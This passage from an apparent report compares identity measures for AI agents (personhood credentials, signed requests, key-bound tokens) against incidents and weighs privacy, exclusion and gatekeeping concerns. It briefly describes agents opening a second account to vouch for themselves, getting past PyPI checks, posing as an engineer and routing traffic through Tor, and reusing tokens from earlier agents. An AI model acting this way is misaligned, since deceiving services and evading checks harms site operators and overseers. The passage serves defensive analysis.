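| Mythos 5's Python package | Probably not | Probably, if PyPI had required them | No |
| hackerbot-claw | No | Might have limited extra accounts | No |
| The bot-name flaw in Claude Code's component | No | No | No |
| The unauthorised Cline release | Possibly, with a token tied to a key | No | No |
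| The theft of Drift's tokens | Possibly, with tokens tied to a key | No | No |
| Consent phishing of people | No | No | No |
| Hossen's agents that approved access | Yes, combined with a record of the task | No | No |

Personhood credentials would have made the biggest difference at myNetwork. The agent could not have enrolled with an issuer, so it could not have opened an account if the site had required a credential from everyone. If a person had lent it a credential, it could have opened one account but not the second, which it used to vouch for itself. The same requirement at PyPI would have been harder to get around than the email and phone checks, which only slowed Mythos 5.

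But GitHub would have had to require a credential from every contributor, including those who have good reasons to avoid one. If the credential had been optional, the agent could still have opened its accounts, and the maintainer would at most have noticed that neither account had proof of a person behind it. A check at registration would also have missed the agents in AISI's tests that reused accounts and tokens left behind by earlier agents.

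Signed requests would have depended on AISI, because the agent had no reason to sign anything while it was pretending to be an engineer in Germany. AISI could have made its test machines add a signature that the agent couldn't remove, which would have let GitHub recognise the traffic. But the agent sent some traffic through Tor, and it is hard to add a signature inside an encrypted connection from outside the agent.

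The hackerbot-claw case is the clearest evidence against relying on disclosure. The account's profile described it as an autonomous AI agent, but the workflows still ran its code. The person who was probably behind the account could have obtained a personhood credential like anyone else. With the bot-name flaw, GitHub could identify exactly which app had made the request, but Anthropic's component didn't check the app's permissions. Reyzelman (2026) makes the general point in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer will identify the visitor without settling "whether to open the door".

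If the stolen token had been tied to a cryptographic key, it would have been harder to publish the Cline release from another machine several days later. Such a key might have helped less at Drift, where the thieves were inside the company's cloud environment and might have been able to take or use the keys as well.

Hossen's experiment on consent requests provides the strongest case for agent credentials. The check that blocked every unwanted approval required information that an agent was using the session, which the experiment supplied. A token that named both the user and the agent would give a real service that information. This would not work for an agent using a browser where its owner had already signed in, because the service would detect only the owner's session.

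### Privacy, exclusion and control

A record of which agent acted for whom also shows what people do. Flanagan, a co-author of *Personhood credentials*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline would ordinarily learn only that somebody had looked at flights. If the agent proves its authority by passing on its instructions, the airline might also learn about the medical condition and the interview. Services that receive the same identifier could then combine what they know.

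Careful design can limit how much services learn about the person behind an agent. A service can check that an agent has permission to buy a ticket without learning who gave it, unless the ticket needs a name. A Hashed User ID that differed from site to site would let each site block an abuser without helping the sites compare records. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or role rather than an individual. That is hard for someone who runs their own agent from their own web address, because the signature points to them either way.

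Flanagan, however, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, because somebody has to pay when the agent spends too much or leaks a secret. An injured party can't recover the loss from a person nobody can trace. Some organisation therefore has to keep a record of which user is behind each agent, and how private the system is depends on which organisation holds that record and when it discloses it.

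These checks can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Someone with a disability may need an agent to use a website that is hard to navigate, and a site that admits only proven humans could refuse that agent. Others have no identity documents, or don't want a company to scan their eyes. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet, since people use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. An archive or a lone researcher could lose that access if sites admitted only signed bots they recognised.

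Meunier and Major state that their protocol gives a site no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But they leave the decision to each site, and a site under heavy load may well turn unsigned bots away.

The objection about control is about who would run the checks. The Web Bot Auth draft has one author at Cloudflare and one at Google. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft announced work in June 2026 on PACT, a protocol intended to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) describes PACT as a way of establishing trust in AI agents "on Cloudflare's network". A coalition is also taking proposals on agent identity to the IETF, and Rijo points out that it has not named its members.

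Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone's approval, because any operator can publish a key at its own address. This guards against a single gatekeeper. But most small sites won't research unfamiliar operators, and will probably accept whatever list of good bots their security provider supplies. A few providers could then decide in practice which agents can use much of the web, even though the standard is open.

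Personhood credentials have a similar problem, because a single issuer could exclude someone from every service that requires its credential. With several issuers, a person refused by one can go to another, but can also collect a credential from each. If a site accepts three issuers, an attacker who wants 1,000 accounts needs the help of 334 people instead of 1,000. That is still far harder than inventing 1,000 email addresses, so a site that mainly wants to prevent large-scale abuse can accept several issuers. This doesn't work for a maintainer who needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person.
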